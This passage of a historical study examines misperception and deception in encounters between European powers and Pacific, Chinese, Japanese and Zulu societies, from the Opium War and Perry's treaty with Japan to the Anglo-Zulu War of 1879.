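In these four cases, how peacefully an encounter began did not predict how it would continue. Tahiti had the most violent beginning, yet trade was flourishing within days, and Cook anchored in the same bay in April 1769, as Royal Museums Greenwich's *A representation of the attack of Captain Wallis in the Dolphin* notes. At Kealakekua, Hawaiians gave Cook the grandest welcome of the four, then killed him four weeks later. The encounter at Port Jackson began the most happily but had the worst outcome. Within a year the governor was having Aboriginal men kidnapped so that the British could learn their language. In 1789 smallpox killed a large part of the people around the harbour, and the settlers kept taking land.

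The next recorded meeting between Māori and Europeans came 127 years after the clash in Golden Bay. But according to Te Ara's *Conflict in Golden Bay*, the clash helped to establish a view among Europeans of Māori as an aggressive people.

Four landfalls are too few to give a general rate, and the answer depends partly on which meeting counts as the first. The first meeting in Hawai'i was a shooting if we start at Kaua'i in 1778, and the same is true of the Sydney region if we start with Cook in 1770. In the cases where relations reversed, the first gestures showed what people wanted that day, and relations changed when the visitors came to want something else, such as a hostage or land. Wendt's theory can accommodate this, because it allows roles to change as the two sides go on dealing with each other, but it makes the opening exchange less important than it first appears. At Port Jackson,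 the men on the beach may have judged the officers' mood correctly, but the British government had already decided in 1786 to found the colony.

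## The Opium War and the opening of Japan, 1839–1864

Five years after the landing at Port Jackson, Lord George Macartney brought a British embassy to the emperor of China. British merchants had already been buying tea at Canton, in the south, for most of the century, and by 1800 the East India Company was buying 23 million pounds of it a year. But the Qing dynasty, which ruled China, kept Western trade to that one port and made foreigners deal with a guild of licensed merchants instead of with officials. Macartney hoped to create direct ties between the British government and the emperor, as Saylor Academy's *The First Opium War* recounts, but he presented his visit as a tribute mission for the emperor's birthday. The court therefore expected him to show respect and not to negotiate. His requests for an ambassador in Beijing and more open ports looked like bad manners, and the emperor refused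 them all.

British merchants learned a good deal about China over another forty years of trade, but the two governments still had no way to talk. *Merchants of War and Peace* traces the British argument for war to what private traders at Canton printed in the 1830s, when Britain's defeat of Napoleon had left them very confident of its power. These men knew China better than almost anyone in London, and they used what they knew to argue for attacking it. Many of them also sold opium from British India in violation of Chinese law.

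### Soldiers who could not get up again

Early in 1839 the Daoguang emperor sent the official Lin Zexu to Canton to end the opium trade without starting a war. Lin forced the foreign merchants to hand over their opium and destroyed it. He then had to persuade the emperor that a war, if it came, would be easy to win.

On 24 July Lin wrote that British ships were too clumsy for China's rivers and that British soldiers fought badly because they bound their legs and feet so tightly. Searle and Zhang's *Soldiers with stiff bodies* traces this idea through the official correspondence. Lin became more certain of it in September, when he visited Macao and saw Europeans in short jackets and close-fitting trousers. A year later he told the emperor that a British soldier who fell over would never get up again, and that even peasants could kill such men.

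The idea predated Lin. Some twenty years earlier, a leading minister had compared the British ashore to fish on dry land. A provincial governor now added that men used to rolling ships would be dizzy when they landed. A prisoner who said he had been to Britain as a child agreed that its people could not fight on land. When local militia caught a few British soldiers who had strayed from their units, Chinese officers took that as proof. Lin also described the tight clothing in his diary, so he probably believed this, though the belief was very convenient for him.

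He also thought that the British could not do without Chinese goods. According to The Victorian Web, he asked in 1839 whether China should withhold rhubarb and tea, since many Chinese believed that the English would die of constipation without rhubarb. He later dropped rhubarb from his argument but still thought tea essential. This was a reasonable guess given how much tea the British bought, but they could have lived without it, even though they would fight to keep it.

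The first belief did more harm because it shaped Chinese strategy. Coastal officials planned to let the British land and then destroy them. In July 1840 the British took Dinghai, a town on an island off Zhejiang, and the provincial governor blamed the local commander for fighting at the harbour instead of waiting inland. The defeat therefore did not discredit the belief. Only the defeat of a commander who had followed the plan could have done that, and even then his superiors could have blamed him for some other mistake.

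### Victories on paper

The emperor had little chance of learning the truth from his officials. In November 1839 two British warships fought a fleet of war junks at Chuanbi, below Canton. The British sank or badly damaged several junks and killed at least 15 Chinese, while one British sailor was wounded. MIT Visualizing Cultures notes that Lin's report gave no hint of defeat and that the emperor believed his side had won a great victory. Charles Elliot, the chief British official on the coast, wrote in May 1840 that an official in Lin's position would rather do little than make large preparations, because preparing would expose his reports of victory as false.

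In January 1841 the British stormed the forts at Chuanbi, and Elliot reached terms with Qishan, the official who had replaced Lin. China would give up Hong Kong, pay six million dollars and let British officials deal with Chinese ones as equals, and the British would hand back Dinghai. Both governments repudiated the agreement. Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, dismissed Elliot for getting far too little, and the emperor had Qishan brought to Beijing in chains for giving away far too much.

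The two men who had watched the forts fall could find a settlement that both preferred to more fighting, but their superiors, Palmerston and the emperor, could not. Palmerston judged that British forces could win better terms, and they did, whereas the emperor still expected to destroy an enemy that his forces could not stop.

In May 1841 the British surrounded Canton, and the Qing general Yishan paid them six million yuan to leave. *Mao Haijian and the Beginning of the End of Dynastic China* (Lawson, 2018) introduces a chapter in which the historian Mao Haijian shows how Yishan explained this to the emperor. Yishan wrote that the British commanders had come to the city wall, pointed to the sky and to their hearts, taken off their hats and bowed. He said they had begged his soldiers to pass on a plea for trade and for repayment of what Canton's merchants owed them. This let him present the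 ransom as a debt payment. The emperor replied that it was not worth haggling with such people, who had now felt his power, and allowed the trade.

Mao attributes the lie to the punishment for losing. The court could execute a commander it found negligent. Qishan, who had mostly told the truth, was awaiting trial, and the emperor had sentenced Lin to exile. Yishan received gifts and honours, and recommended 554 officers and men for rewards, which gave most officials in Canton a reason to support his story. Mao also considers Lin honest about the most important things, which is hard to reconcile with Lin's report on Chuanbi.

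On 28 July, believing the war was over, the emperor ordered the reinforcements on the coast to go home. Elliot's successor, Sir Henry Pottinger, arrived the next month to carry the war north. In August 1842, with British ships on the Yangtze at Nanjing, Qing negotiators signed a treaty that opened five ports and gave Britain Hong Kong.

### What the shogun's government knew

The emperor of Japan lived in Kyoto and had almost no power. Shoguns of the Tokugawa family had governed since the early seventeenth century from Edo, now Tokyo, and they allowed no Europeans except the Dutch to trade with Japan. The Dutch lived on Deshima, a small artificial island at Nagasaki, and had to supply news as one condition of trading. When a ship came in, interpreters questioned the head of the trading post, and the city's magistrate passed the answers to Edo.

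The shogun's government followed the Opium War closely. In July 1842 the Dutch reported that Britain meant to force open Japan's ports once the war in China ended. Less than six weeks later, the government revoked an 1825 order to drive off foreign ships by force, and told its officials to give them firewood and water instead.

In 1844 King Willem II of the Netherlands wrote to the shogun. He warned that Britain wanted markets and that steamships had shortened distances. He advised the shogun to soften his laws against foreigners before a war destroyed Japan. The senior councillors answered that ancestral law allowed diplomatic relations only with Korea and the Ryukyu islands, and trade only with China and the Netherlands. They asked the king not to write again.

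*King Willem II's 1844 Letter to the Shogun* (Matsukata 2011) argues from the Dutch archives that the king's advice was self-interested. His ministers mainly wanted to find out whether the edict of 1842 meant that Japan was opening. They hoped it did not, because they wanted to keep the Dutch monopoly, so Japan's refusal pleased them. In 1851 the Dutch authorities in Batavia, now Jakarta, knew that the United States was planning an expedition to Japan but left it out of their report to avoid "unnecessary anxiety". By 1852 they had changed their minds and sent a new head of the trading post, Jan Donker Curtius, with news of the expedition, a letter from the governor-general and a draft treaty that Japan could sign before the Americans came. The Japanese government accepted the letter on condition that nobody expected a reply.

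Some officials also heard about America firsthand from Manjiro. According to *Black Ships & Samurai* (Dower 2008), an American ship rescued him after a shipwreck in 1841, when he was 14. He lived in Massachusetts and joined the California gold rush. When he returned to Japan in 1851, samurai officials questioned him at length about railways, steamships and the telegraph.

The shogun's government still had no fleet and few good guns when the Americans arrived, although it had known that they were coming, roughly when, and what had happened to China. One reason was that it distrusted the Dutch, who had passed on the warnings. In the discussions over Willem's letter, the Nagasaki magistrate complained that the Dutch were always sly and kept repeating stories about their enemies to make themselves useful. The stories were true, although he was right about the Dutch motives. Germany made a similar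 mistake with Russia's warning in July 1914.

Past refusals had also worked. The government had turned away Russian envoys in 1793 and 1805, and each written refusal made the ancestral law look older and firmer than it was. In 1846 Commodore James Biddle came to Edo Bay with two American warships and asked about trade. The Japanese told him to leave, and he did. An official who remembered Biddle had some reason to expect the next American commodore to leave too.

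Even with warning of what was coming, the shogunate found it hard to prepare. It still had to find money for coastal guns. The shoguns had banned large warships since 1609, and most troops and guns belonged to the daimyo, the lords who governed their own domains. In 1853 one lord complained that the government had put off expelling foreigners in 1842 to give everyone time to rearm, but that more than a decade later the lords' weapons were hardly better.

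### Perry's first visit

Commodore Matthew Perry reached Uraga, at the mouth of Edo Bay, on 8 July 1853, with two steamships towing two sloops. As Japanese guard boats surrounded the flagship, a Japanese interpreter called out in English, "I can speak Dutch." The Americans had brought a Dutch speaker, so the two sides could at least talk.

In his letter, President Millard Fillmore asked for friendship, trade, a port where steamships could take on coal, and kind treatment for shipwrecked sailors. He suggested that if Japan doubted trade was safe, it could try it for five or ten years. Perry was less gentle in his own letter, writing that he had brought only four of his smaller ships as evidence of his friendly intentions, but would return in the spring with a much larger force if necessary. His boats surveyed the bay without permission, and on 14 July he landed with 300 armed men, handed over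 the letters and left without negotiating.

*Meiji Japan Through Contemporary Sources*, a collection of translated documents, includes another letter that Perry supposedly sent ashore with a white flag. Its writer accuses the Japanese of sinning against "divine principles" by refusing trade, and warns that if they chose war they would certainly lose and should then raise the white flag so that the ships would stop firing. Historians dispute whether Perry wrote it. The text survives only in Japanese, no American account of the voyage includes it, and its talk of sin is unlike the language of the letter he certainly delivered. Its absence from American accounts is weak evidence, though, because Perry's orders allowed force only as a last resort, so he would have had good reason to leave out such a threat.

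A lord writing in early August complained that the Americans had presented a white flag "to signify the will to conclude peace". This suggests that a story about a flag had reached Edo within weeks. But if the disputed letter is genuine, the Americans had supplied the flag for the Japanese to surrender with, and he mistook it for an American request for peace.

### Abe asks the lords

The shogun died on 27 July. Abe Masahiro, the senior councillor who led the government, sent translations of the American letters to the lords and officials on 5 August and asked for their honest opinions, promising to excuse even offensive ones. The Tokugawa did not normally consult the lords on foreign policy. Abe may have hoped to share the blame for an unpopular decision, but he also revealed that the government did not know what to do.

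Tokugawa Nariaki, the lord of Mito and a relative of the shogun, gave ten reasons against making peace. He argued that trade would bring back Christianity, exchange gold and copper for wool and glass, and encourage the Russians and British to demand the same terms. Willem had told the Japanese to trade to avoid China's fate, but Nariaki concluded from the Opium War that foreigners began with trade and ended with unreasonable demands.

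Nariaki thought that Japanese swordsmen could beat American guns at close quarters. Men could go aboard as if for a friendly talk, stab the captain and cut down the crew on deck, where the ship's cannon could not hit them. This resembles Lin's belief that foreigners were helpless on land, but Nariaki did not rely on close combat alone. He also wanted to buy steamships and artillery from the Dutch at once.

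His case for war included a proposal to deceive the Japanese people rather than the Americans. He asked the government to order publicly that the foreigners be expelled, while its officials for maritime defence kept the possibility of peace secret. He argued that preparing for war would do no harm if peace came, but that people who expected peace would be helpless if they had to fight.

Ii Naosuke, the lord of Hikone, answered in October that Japan had no warships able to oppose an invasion and could not retake its outlying islands if an enemy seized them. He advised avoiding war for the time being, trading through the Dutch, and building merchant ships whose crews could secretly train as a navy. Once Japan was strong, it could restrict trade again. Ii and Nariaki agreed that Japan was too weak at sea and had to rearm. Ii thought concessions would give Japan time to rearm, while Nariaki thought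 they would take away its will to do so, and he could point to the years wasted since 1842.

### The second visit

The government hoped for delay. It told a Russian squadron at Nagasaki that the old restrictions could not last but would take three to five years to change. Perry came back within months, with a squadron that grew to nine ships carrying more than 100 guns.

According to the diary of Hayashi Akira, the chief Japanese negotiator, Perry threatened war if Japan rejected his proposals. He claimed to have fifty ships nearby and fifty more in California, and said he could bring a hundred warships within twenty days. McOmie (2022), in *What's in a word?*, calls this a bluff. Perry already had about a quarter of the American navy with him and had no reserves. No American source mentions the threat, which would have violated his instructions.

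If Hayashi recorded the threat correctly, any Japanese belief in those hundred ships would have widened the bargaining range. On the Japanese side, only the interpreter Moriyama Einosuke heard the words in English. He had learned much of the language from Ranald MacDonald, an American adventurer confined at Nagasaki. McOmie thinks Moriyama may have seen through the bluff, though he helped report it to the council.

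The Japanese had already decided to make concessions. In their formal reply on 8 March they admitted that clinging to ancient laws would "misunderstand the spirit of the age". They would provide supplies to ships and help castaways, but would not yet allow trade. Perry stopped pressing for trade and concentrated on ports.

The two sides also exchanged presents. In 1853 Japanese officials had refused weapons as gifts, but now they accepted Colt pistols. The Americans set up a telegraph and a miniature steam locomotive that ran on a circular track, and a large party of samurai came to watch. Perry's presents showed the Japanese what Americans could make, unlike Moctezuma's gifts of gold, which had shown the Spaniards the wealth they could take from Mexico.

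A present could still cause trouble. At Nagasaki that winter, a Russian sailor gave a Japanese man an empty bottle, which Japanese law did not allow him to keep. Moriyama asked to return it. When a Russian officer told him to throw it into the water, he replied that the Japanese had to bring it back, and the Russians could then throw it in themselves. The novelist Ivan Goncharov, who was on board, concluded that Japan would not open soon, but it signed its first Western treaty within three months.

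### The Ryukyus

Perry also wanted a port in the Ryukyu islands, which now form Okinawa Prefecture. Their king sent tribute to China but was also subordinate to Satsuma, a powerful domain in southern Japan whose lords had conquered the islands in 1609. The islanders hid their ties to Satsuma from the Chinese, who knew but preferred not to make an issue of it. This arrangement suited all three parties until a foreigner asked which country the islands belonged to.

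The Japanese answered on 15 March that the Ryukyus were very distant and that they could not discuss opening a port there. The English version called the islands "a very distant country", but *A New Interpretation of the Bakufu's Refusal to Open the Ryukyus* (2018) finds that the Japanese text has no word for "country". The shogun's government described the northern domain of Matsumae in almost the same way, and nobody in Edo thought Matsumae was independent. The government was deliberately vague to discourage American interest in both places.

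Despite the vagueness, Perry saw no reason why Americans should not deal freely with the islands, and in July he signed a treaty with their king. Meanwhile, Abe drafted answers for Japanese officials to give if the Americans asked again. The officials were to say that the Ryukyus belonged to both China and Japan, and to insist on Japan's share, because otherwise the Americans might take the islands.

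But the Japanese government still did not understand that Western governments regarded a treaty as an act of an independent state. When the Dutch asked in 1857 about making their own agreement with the Ryukyus, the government raised no objection, because it thought the islands would remain subordinate to Japan whatever they signed.

### Who could speak for Japan?

Perry never fully understood the difference between the emperor's officials and the shogun's. Fillmore had addressed his letter to the emperor, and Perry called the men he met "Imperial Commissioners", though they served the shogun. Dower thinks this did not matter in practice, because Perry was dealing with the people who held power.

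In 1854 the shogun's government made the treaty, opened the ports and kept the lords from attacking anyone. But it governed in the emperor's name and did not control the armies of the great domains. If the emperor objected, or a lord thought the foreigners had gone too far, a treaty with the shogun might not hold. Americans who believed they had an agreement with the emperor had no reason to worry about this, but it became a problem for them within ten years.

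### Either or both

By late March the negotiators had settled most of the terms. The ports of Shimoda and Hakodate would open for supplies, and shipwrecked Americans would go free. On 28 March, after a banquet with plenty to drink, Perry insisted that the United States be allowed to place a consul at Shimoda.

Hayashi answered that ships buying only fuel, water and food did not need a consul, and that no foreigners except the Chinese and Dutch could live in Japan. In the American account, he then agreed that a consul could come after eighteen months. Hirayama Kenjiro, a Japanese official who took notes that day, recorded only that both sides would leave the question for now, and that the Americans would send nobody for at least eighteen months.

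The historian Mitani Hiroshi, whose work McOmie follows here, thinks Moriyama created the difference deliberately. Moriyama seems to have left out Hayashi's wish to postpone the matter when he spoke to the Americans, and to have presented Perry's demand as a hope for the future when he spoke to Hayashi. Each side could then believe it had not given way. Hirayama complained that "the tongue of a lowly interpreter" was deciding great affairs of state.

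The disagreement then became part of the treaty. Article XI of the U.S. government's *Treaty with Japan, March 31, 1854* allows a consul after eighteen months "provided that either of the two governments deem such arrangement necessary". The other versions of the treaty do not all agree on this condition.

| Text | Whose wish for a consul is enough | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| English | Either government | Perry |
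| Dutch | Either government | Translators on both sides |
| Chinese | Both must want one | Translators on both sides |
| Japanese, translated from the Chinese | Both must want one | The four Japanese commissioners |
| Japanese, translated from the Dutch | Either government | Not the text given to Perry |

Only the United States wanted a consul, so "either" let it send one at any time after the delay, while "both" gave Japan a veto.

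The negotiators had worked mainly in Dutch, and the English version followed the Dutch. Hirayama and the American interpreter Samuel Wells Williams checked the Chinese text against it. They corrected a discrepancy about how far Americans could walk from Shimoda, but Williams missed the change to Article XI. At the ceremony on 31 March, the Japanese commissioners refused to sign the same copy as Perry. They gave him a Japanese text they had already signed, which he could not read, and he signed the English one in front of them.

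Mitani concludes that the commissioners deceived their own government as well as the Americans, because they told the council in Edo that the Chinese version was the official one. His case depends heavily on Hirayama's notes and on inferences about motive, since someone altered other Japanese records of the talks. An error in just the clause that the two sides could not agree on, followed by a refusal to sign a common text, looks more like a decision than a simple mistake, though a mistake is possible. On this view some of the Japanese knew what they had done, so it was not a double mistaken identity. Italy and Ethiopia later quarreled over two versions of the Treaty of Wuchale.

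### Harris at Shimoda

The veto lasted less than a year. In the winter of 1854–55 the Russians bribed another interpreter with gifts and obtained a Dutch copy of Perry's treaty. Japan's negotiators had been telling them that the treaty allowed no consul, but the Dutch text did, and the Russians demanded the same right. Their own treaty, signed in February 1855, let the Russian government appoint a consul whenever it thought one indispensable. Article IX of Perry's treaty gave the United States any privilege that Japan granted to another nation, so the Americans could now claim a consul whichever version of Article XI was correct.

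Townsend Harris, the first American consul, landed at Shimoda in August 1856. The officials there said they had not expected him. They understood the treaty to allow a consul only if both countries wanted one, and they asked him to leave and return in a year. Harris relied on the treaty's English text and refused. The officials housed him in a temple while the government in Edo decided what to do, and it let him stay.

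Japan could have held to its own version of the treaty only by removing an American official by force. The differences between the two texts had allowed both sides to finish the talks in 1854 without a fight. By 1856 Japan had less reason to fight, because the Russians had already won the same right to station a consul.

Harris then spent almost two years pressing for real trade. Britain was at war with China again, and he told the Japanese that it would be better to sign a treaty with a man who had come alone than with one who brought fifty warships. They signed in July 1858. The emperor had refused his approval, but Ii Naosuke, who now led the government, went ahead without it. In 1860 samurai, mostly from Nariaki's domain of Mito, killed Ii outside Edo castle.

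### Kagoshima and Shimonoseki

In September 1862 the father of the lord of Satsuma was travelling near Yokohama with a large escort. Four British riders met the procession and did not get out of its way, and the escort killed one of them, a merchant called Charles Richardson. The escort thought the riders had insulted a great lord, while the British thought the treaty allowed them to ride on that public road.

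Britain demanded compensation from the shogun, who paid, and from Satsuma, which did not. In August 1863 seven British warships went to Kagoshima, Satsuma's chief town, and seized three of its steamers to force a settlement. Satsuma's shore batteries opened fire in the middle of a storm. The British guns started fires that burned much of the town, but the batteries killed thirteen British sailors, including the captain of the flagship, and the squadron left without the money.

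Both sides could call the battle at Kagoshima a success. Satsuma had seen what modern naval guns could do to a town, and the British had learned that the domain could fight. A few months later Satsuma paid the indemnity and asked for British help in buying warships. This change is sometimes exaggerated, since Satsuma's leaders already owned steamers and had never been among the strongest supporters of expelling foreigners.

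Choshu, a domain at the western end of Japan's main island, was much more hostile. In 1863 the emperor's court pressed the shogun into naming 25 June as the date for expelling the foreigners. The shogun's officials did not mean to fight, but Choshu took the order literally and fired on American, French and Dutch ships in the strait of Shimonoseki. American and French warships retaliated in July, but Choshu repaired its batteries and kept the strait closed.

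Two young Choshu samurai, Ito Hirobumi and Inoue Kaoru, had gone secretly to London to study. When they heard what was happening, they hurried home and told the domain's leaders that Choshu could not win, but the leaders did not change course. In September 1864 seventeen British, French, Dutch and American ships destroyed the batteries and landed men to take the guns. Choshu agreed within days to open the strait, and Ito helped interpret at the talks.

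This is good evidence that information alone can fail to change policy, because Choshu's leaders had the facts from men of their own domain who had seen Britain and, unlike the Dutch, had no trade monopoly to protect. Defeat alone did not settle the matter either, and reformers still had to win a civil war inside Choshu that winter. They then bought modern rifles and allied with Satsuma in 1866. The two domains overthrew the shogun's government in the emperor's name in 1868, and kept the treaties they had once blamed it for signing.

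### Why there was no larger war

Perry's modest aims explain much of the peace of 1854. Britain had fought China for trade, compensation and territory, whereas Perry accepted supplies, access to two harbours and a promise to help shipwrecked sailors, and left trade for later. *The United States and the Opening of China and Japan* (Eichleter, 2012) describes the agreement as more a treaty of friendship than of commerce. Edo could accept these terms because they required it to give up little that it valued more than peace. Perry also had orders to avoid war and too few ships to fight a long one.

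Luck also helped. Matsukata notes that British interest in East Asia declined after 1850 as trouble grew in the Ottoman Empire, so Britain, which had the strongest navy, did not come first. When Rear Admiral James Stirling reached Nagasaki in September 1854, Britain was at war with Russia, and he was mainly concerned with Russian ships. A Japanese interpreter mistook his letter for a demand to open every port to trade. The mistake led to a treaty, but it could easily have ended worse. Perry's chaplain could easily have caused trouble too when he walked towards Edo during the negotiations of March 1854. Japanese officials complained, Moriyama explained the danger in English, and Perry called the chaplain back before there was any violence.

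Knowledge had been most useful to Japan much earlier, though it did not give the country a navy or persuade Choshu. The Dutch report of July 1842 led Edo to withdraw the order to drive off foreign ships by force. If that order had still been in effect in July 1853, the gunners at Uraga would have had to fire on Perry's squadron, as they had fired on an unarmed American merchant ship, the *Morrison*, in 1837.

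## Wars in Zululand and Ethiopia, 1879–1896

Edo had avoided a war with strangers partly by acting on a Dutch report. Britain and Italy had long been in contact with their opponents, yet each suffered a crushing defeat by an enemy it had expected to beat. The British and the Zulu had been neighbours for more than thirty years when they went to war in 1879, and an Italian envoy had spent years at the court of Menelik of Ethiopia before their countries fought in 1895. All four sides had interpreters, traders and a long record of messages, which ought to have corrected the worst misjudgments.

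### A border the Zulu king thought he had won

The Zulu kingdom lay between the British colony of Natal and the Transvaal, a republic of Dutch-speaking farmers known as Boers. It had been at peace with Natal since the colony's founding in 1843 but disputed a stretch of border with the Boers. In an 1879 sermon reprinted by South African History Online, Bishop John Colenso of Natal counted eighteen messages about the border that the Zulu had sent to Natal in fifteen years, but Natal did very little about them.

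Cetshwayo, who became king after his father's death in 1872, wanted British support against the Boers. He invited Theophilus Shepstone, Natal's Secretary for Native Affairs, to preside at his installation. Shepstone then annexed the Transvaal for Britain in 1877, became its administrator and took up the Boer claim (Cope, *The Origins of the Anglo-Zulu War*, 1995). Cetshwayo complained that Shepstone was "no more a father but a firebrand". But when Sir Henry Bulwer, the lieutenant-governor of Natal, offered arbitration in December 1877, the king accepted at once. Bulwer's messengers said the king's councillors looked like men who had been carrying a heavy burden and had just heard they could put it down.

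Three commissioners from Natal heard the Boer and Zulu cases at Rorke's Drift, a river crossing, in March and April 1878. One was Shepstone's brother, and at first the Zulu delegates refused to question any witnesses. They became more trusting as the commissioners treated both delegations as equals. According to Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, the commissioners rejected one Transvaal document as a fabrication because it described a meeting with Shepstone but was dated nearly eight weeks before he arrived for it. Their report of 20 June supported the Zulu claim.

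Cetshwayo had already told Bulwer he could see that Natal wanted to treat him justly. He was right about Bulwer, but Sir Bartle Frere, the High Commissioner for southern Africa, had the final say.

### Frere's conspiracy

Lord Carnarvon, the colonial secretary, had chosen Frere to unite the British colonies and Boer republics of southern Africa under the British flag, a plan known as confederation. Frere decided the Zulu kingdom stood in the way. An award in its favour might set off a Boer revolt in the Transvaal, and the politicians of the Cape Colony did not want to help govern an interior that still had powerful African armies.

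Frere also came to believe that Cetshwayo was behind a general African conspiracy against white rule. Bulwer answered him in detail in June 1878, arguing that each recent disturbance had local causes. Frere once wrote that chiefs put nothing in writing, so outsiders could generally know what passed between them only by the results. By that rule, any outbreak in southern Africa was evidence against Cetshwayo, and the lack of intercepted messages did not help clear him. Cope finds that Frere often referred to a mass of proof but never produced it. Frere shows an extreme form of the habit Jervis described, of seeing a single plan behind other people's scattered actions.

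Cetshwayo sent envoys to other African rulers. *Zulu Strategic and Tactical Options in the Face of the British Invasion* (Laband, 1998) describes approaches in 1878 to the Sotho, the Mpondo and the Pedi, none of which produced an alliance. By late 1878 Cetshwayo had good reason to look for help, since British troops were gathering on his border.

Frere's view of the Zulu army's strength also varied with whether he was asking for reinforcements or planning to attack. He telegraphed London for troops on the grounds that 40,000 to 60,000 Zulu warriors across the river were "burning to clear out White men". But he also hoped that all difficulties with them would be over by about March 1879. Shepstone had encouraged this hope by claiming that many Zulu wanted a war so that the British would free them from their king.

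### An ultimatum that London had not approved

On 11 December 1878, British officials read out the border award to Cetshwayo's representatives beside the Thukela River. According to Luscombe's *The Ultimatum*, the Zulu were pleased until the officials went on to a list of demands. The award also let white farmers keep their farms on the land it gave to the Zulu, so, as Colenso pointed out, Cetshwayo could not settle people or graze cattle there.

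Cetshwayo could have met some of the demands. The sons of a border chief, Sihayo, had crossed into Natal in July, seized two of their father's runaway wives and killed them. Frere demanded a fine in cattle and the surrender of the sons for trial. He demanded another fine because some Zulu had stopped two men surveying near the river, detained them for about an hour and taken a pipe and a handkerchief.

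But Frere also gave Cetshwayo thirty days to agree to disband his army and accept a British official to supervise his government. Zulu men served in regiments of men about the same age. The regiments also tended the king's cattle, collected tribute and policed the country, and their members needed the king's permission to marry. Disbanding them would have left Cetshwayo with little of his power as king. Cope concludes that Frere designed the ultimatum to bring about a war.

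The government in London did not want a war with the Zulu. Sir Michael Hicks Beach, who had replaced Carnarvon early in 1878, asked for a peaceful settlement in his first private letter to Frere. In November, with the government worried about Russia and Afghanistan, he wrote, "We cannot now have a Zulu war" (quoted in the BBC's *Zulu*). Hansard records that on 16 December, five days after the ultimatum was read, he assured the House of Commons that the situation was not as bad as a news telegram implied. Natal had no telegraph link to London, and Frere's last message had mentioned only the award and "further communications".

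In March 1879 the government censured Frere but left him in his post. Charles Dilke, an opposition member, attacked this decision in the Commons and accused ministers of ignoring warning signs. They had received memoranda from the army in Natal in which "defence" meant sending four columns towards Cetshwayo's capital. Dilke wanted to embarrass them, but the despatches he quoted were real. The Colonial Office had also agreed in principle that Zululand should come under British rule, though it always found a reason to wait. Frere therefore defied London more over when to act and whether to risk a war than over the final aim. Cope thinks a quick victory would almost certainly have saved him from censure.

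### The war Cetshwayo planned

According to Hansard, Dilke said that Cetshwayo consented to some of the demands, while Laband writes that the 11 January deadline passed without an answer. Both accounts can be true, because Frere wanted Cetshwayo to accept all the demands. The invasion began on the day of the deadline.

Lord Chelmsford, the British commander, had 17,929 men, of whom 5,476 were British regulars. Cetshwayo's army had a nominal strength of about 40,000, but probably about 29,000 men turned out in January. Cetshwayo had spies in Natal, the Transvaal and the Portuguese port at Delagoa Bay, and knew a great deal about the size and direction of the British columns. He guessed correctly that the British would not land on his coast and that the Swazi, his enemies to the north, would wait to see who was winning. He could therefore send most of his men against the column that had crossed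 at Rorke's Drift, because he knew it was the strongest and that Chelmsford was with it.

Cetshwayo had learned from John Dunn, a trader who had sold him guns and become one of his chiefs, that Britain could keep sending soldiers indefinitely. The Zulu could not fight for long, because their soldiers were also farmers. So Cetshwayo hoped to win quickly, threaten the borders of Natal or the Transvaal, and negotiate before British reinforcements came. He told his commanders not to cross into British territory, because an invasion would oblige Britain to seek a complete victory and because he wanted the world to see that he was defending himself. By one account, he also privately told his general Ntshingwayo to send chiefs to talk to the British before attacking them.

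Cetshwayo, the Zulu king, forbade attacks on fortified positions. In 1838 the Zulu had been badly defeated when they charged Boers inside a laager, a ring of wagons, at Blood River, but they had beaten Boers and other settlers in the open. They concluded that they would win if they could catch the British outside their defences. The lesson was sensible but drew on old evidence, since the Zulu had not fought white troops for forty-one years and Boer muskets had fired much more slowly than the breech-loading rifles British infantry now carried.

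### Isandlwana

Chelmsford also wanted a battle in the open. He had just fought the Xhosa on the Cape frontier, where his main difficulty had been getting the enemy to stand and fight. He divided his army partly to tempt the Zulu into attacking, and assumed any column could beat them with its rifles.

Lord Chelmsford, the British commander, had plenty of information about the Zulu army. In 1878 he had F. B. Fynney, an official in Natal, compile a booklet that estimated its strength at 41,900 men and described how it fought. The centre advanced to hold the enemy while two "horns" ran round the sides. Boers who had fought the Zulu also advised the British to form a laager, a defensive ring of wagons, every night.

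On 20 January Chelmsford camped below a hill called Isandlwana without forming a laager or digging trenches. His scouts met some Zulu to the south-east on the 21st, and before dawn the next day he marched off with about half the column to find what he took to be the main army. The main army, more than 20,000 men, was in a valley a few miles north-east of the camp. The Zulu had probably not intended to fight until the following day, but they attacked when British horsemen came upon them late in the morning.

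About 1,800 soldiers were in the camp or reached it that morning. Their firing line was thin, but it pinned down the Zulu centre until the horns of the Zulu army got behind the line. More than 1,300 of the defenders died, including Anthony Durnford, one of the three commissioners who had found in favour of the Zulu. Estimates of the Zulu dead run from 1,000 to 3,000. Thompson, a historian of the war, quotes a colleague who compared the evidence to a jigsaw with only a few edge pieces left, so detailed accounts of who gave which order are suspect.

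The Zulu also misjudged their chances against the British in the open. On the day of Isandlwana, another Zulu force ambushed a British column on the march at Nyezane, near the coast, and the British closed up and drove it off with rifle fire. At Isandlwana the Zulu had beaten a badly placed enemy, and Laband attributes Zulu successes in the war more to British overconfidence and incompetence than to superior Zulu tactics.

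### Why victory did not bring talks

Cetshwayo's plan began to fail within hours. Between 3,000 and 5,000 of his men, who had missed most of the fighting, crossed the river against his orders and attacked the small British post at Rorke's Drift, which held out. The rest went home because they had to purify themselves after killing and needed food and rest. Although the king had won the battle, he no longer had an army in the field to use as a threat.

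Cetshwayo sent messages asking for peace. Colenso knew one of them only from confused newspaper reports, but he thought the king was saying that the war was a dreadful mistake, that he had ordered his young men not to cross at Rorke's Drift, and that he had struck only in self-defence. Colenso was the king's strongest defender in Natal, but the king's conduct supports this reading, because his main army did not enter the colony when it was almost undefended. The British had little interest in his restraint. They had seen several thousand Zulu cross the river, and they could explain why the others had not followed by pointing to Zulu losses.

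A victory can make peace harder to reach. Suppose that Britain disputes a prize worth 100, has a 95 percent chance of winning and expects to lose 2 by fighting. War is worth 93 to Britain, so it will accept nothing less. A defeat that raises the expected loss to 15 should lower its demand to 80, and Cetshwayo was hoping for a reduction of this kind. But if Britain would also lose 30 in reputation by making peace straight after a defeat, it would need at least 110, which is more than the whole prize.

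The government had told Frere on 20 March not to annex Zululand or settle the terms of peace himself. It still sent large reinforcements, because it wanted a victory first. Chelmsford, who knew his replacement was on the way, set conditions for peace that Cetshwayo could not meet, and marched on the capital. On 4 July he fought the Zulu at Ulundi with his infantry formed into a hollow square. Fewer than 20 of his men and many hundreds of Zulu died there. The British captured Cetshwayo in August, exiled him and divided his kingdom among thirteen chiefs. Estimates of Zulu deaths in the whole war range from about 7,000 to 10,000.

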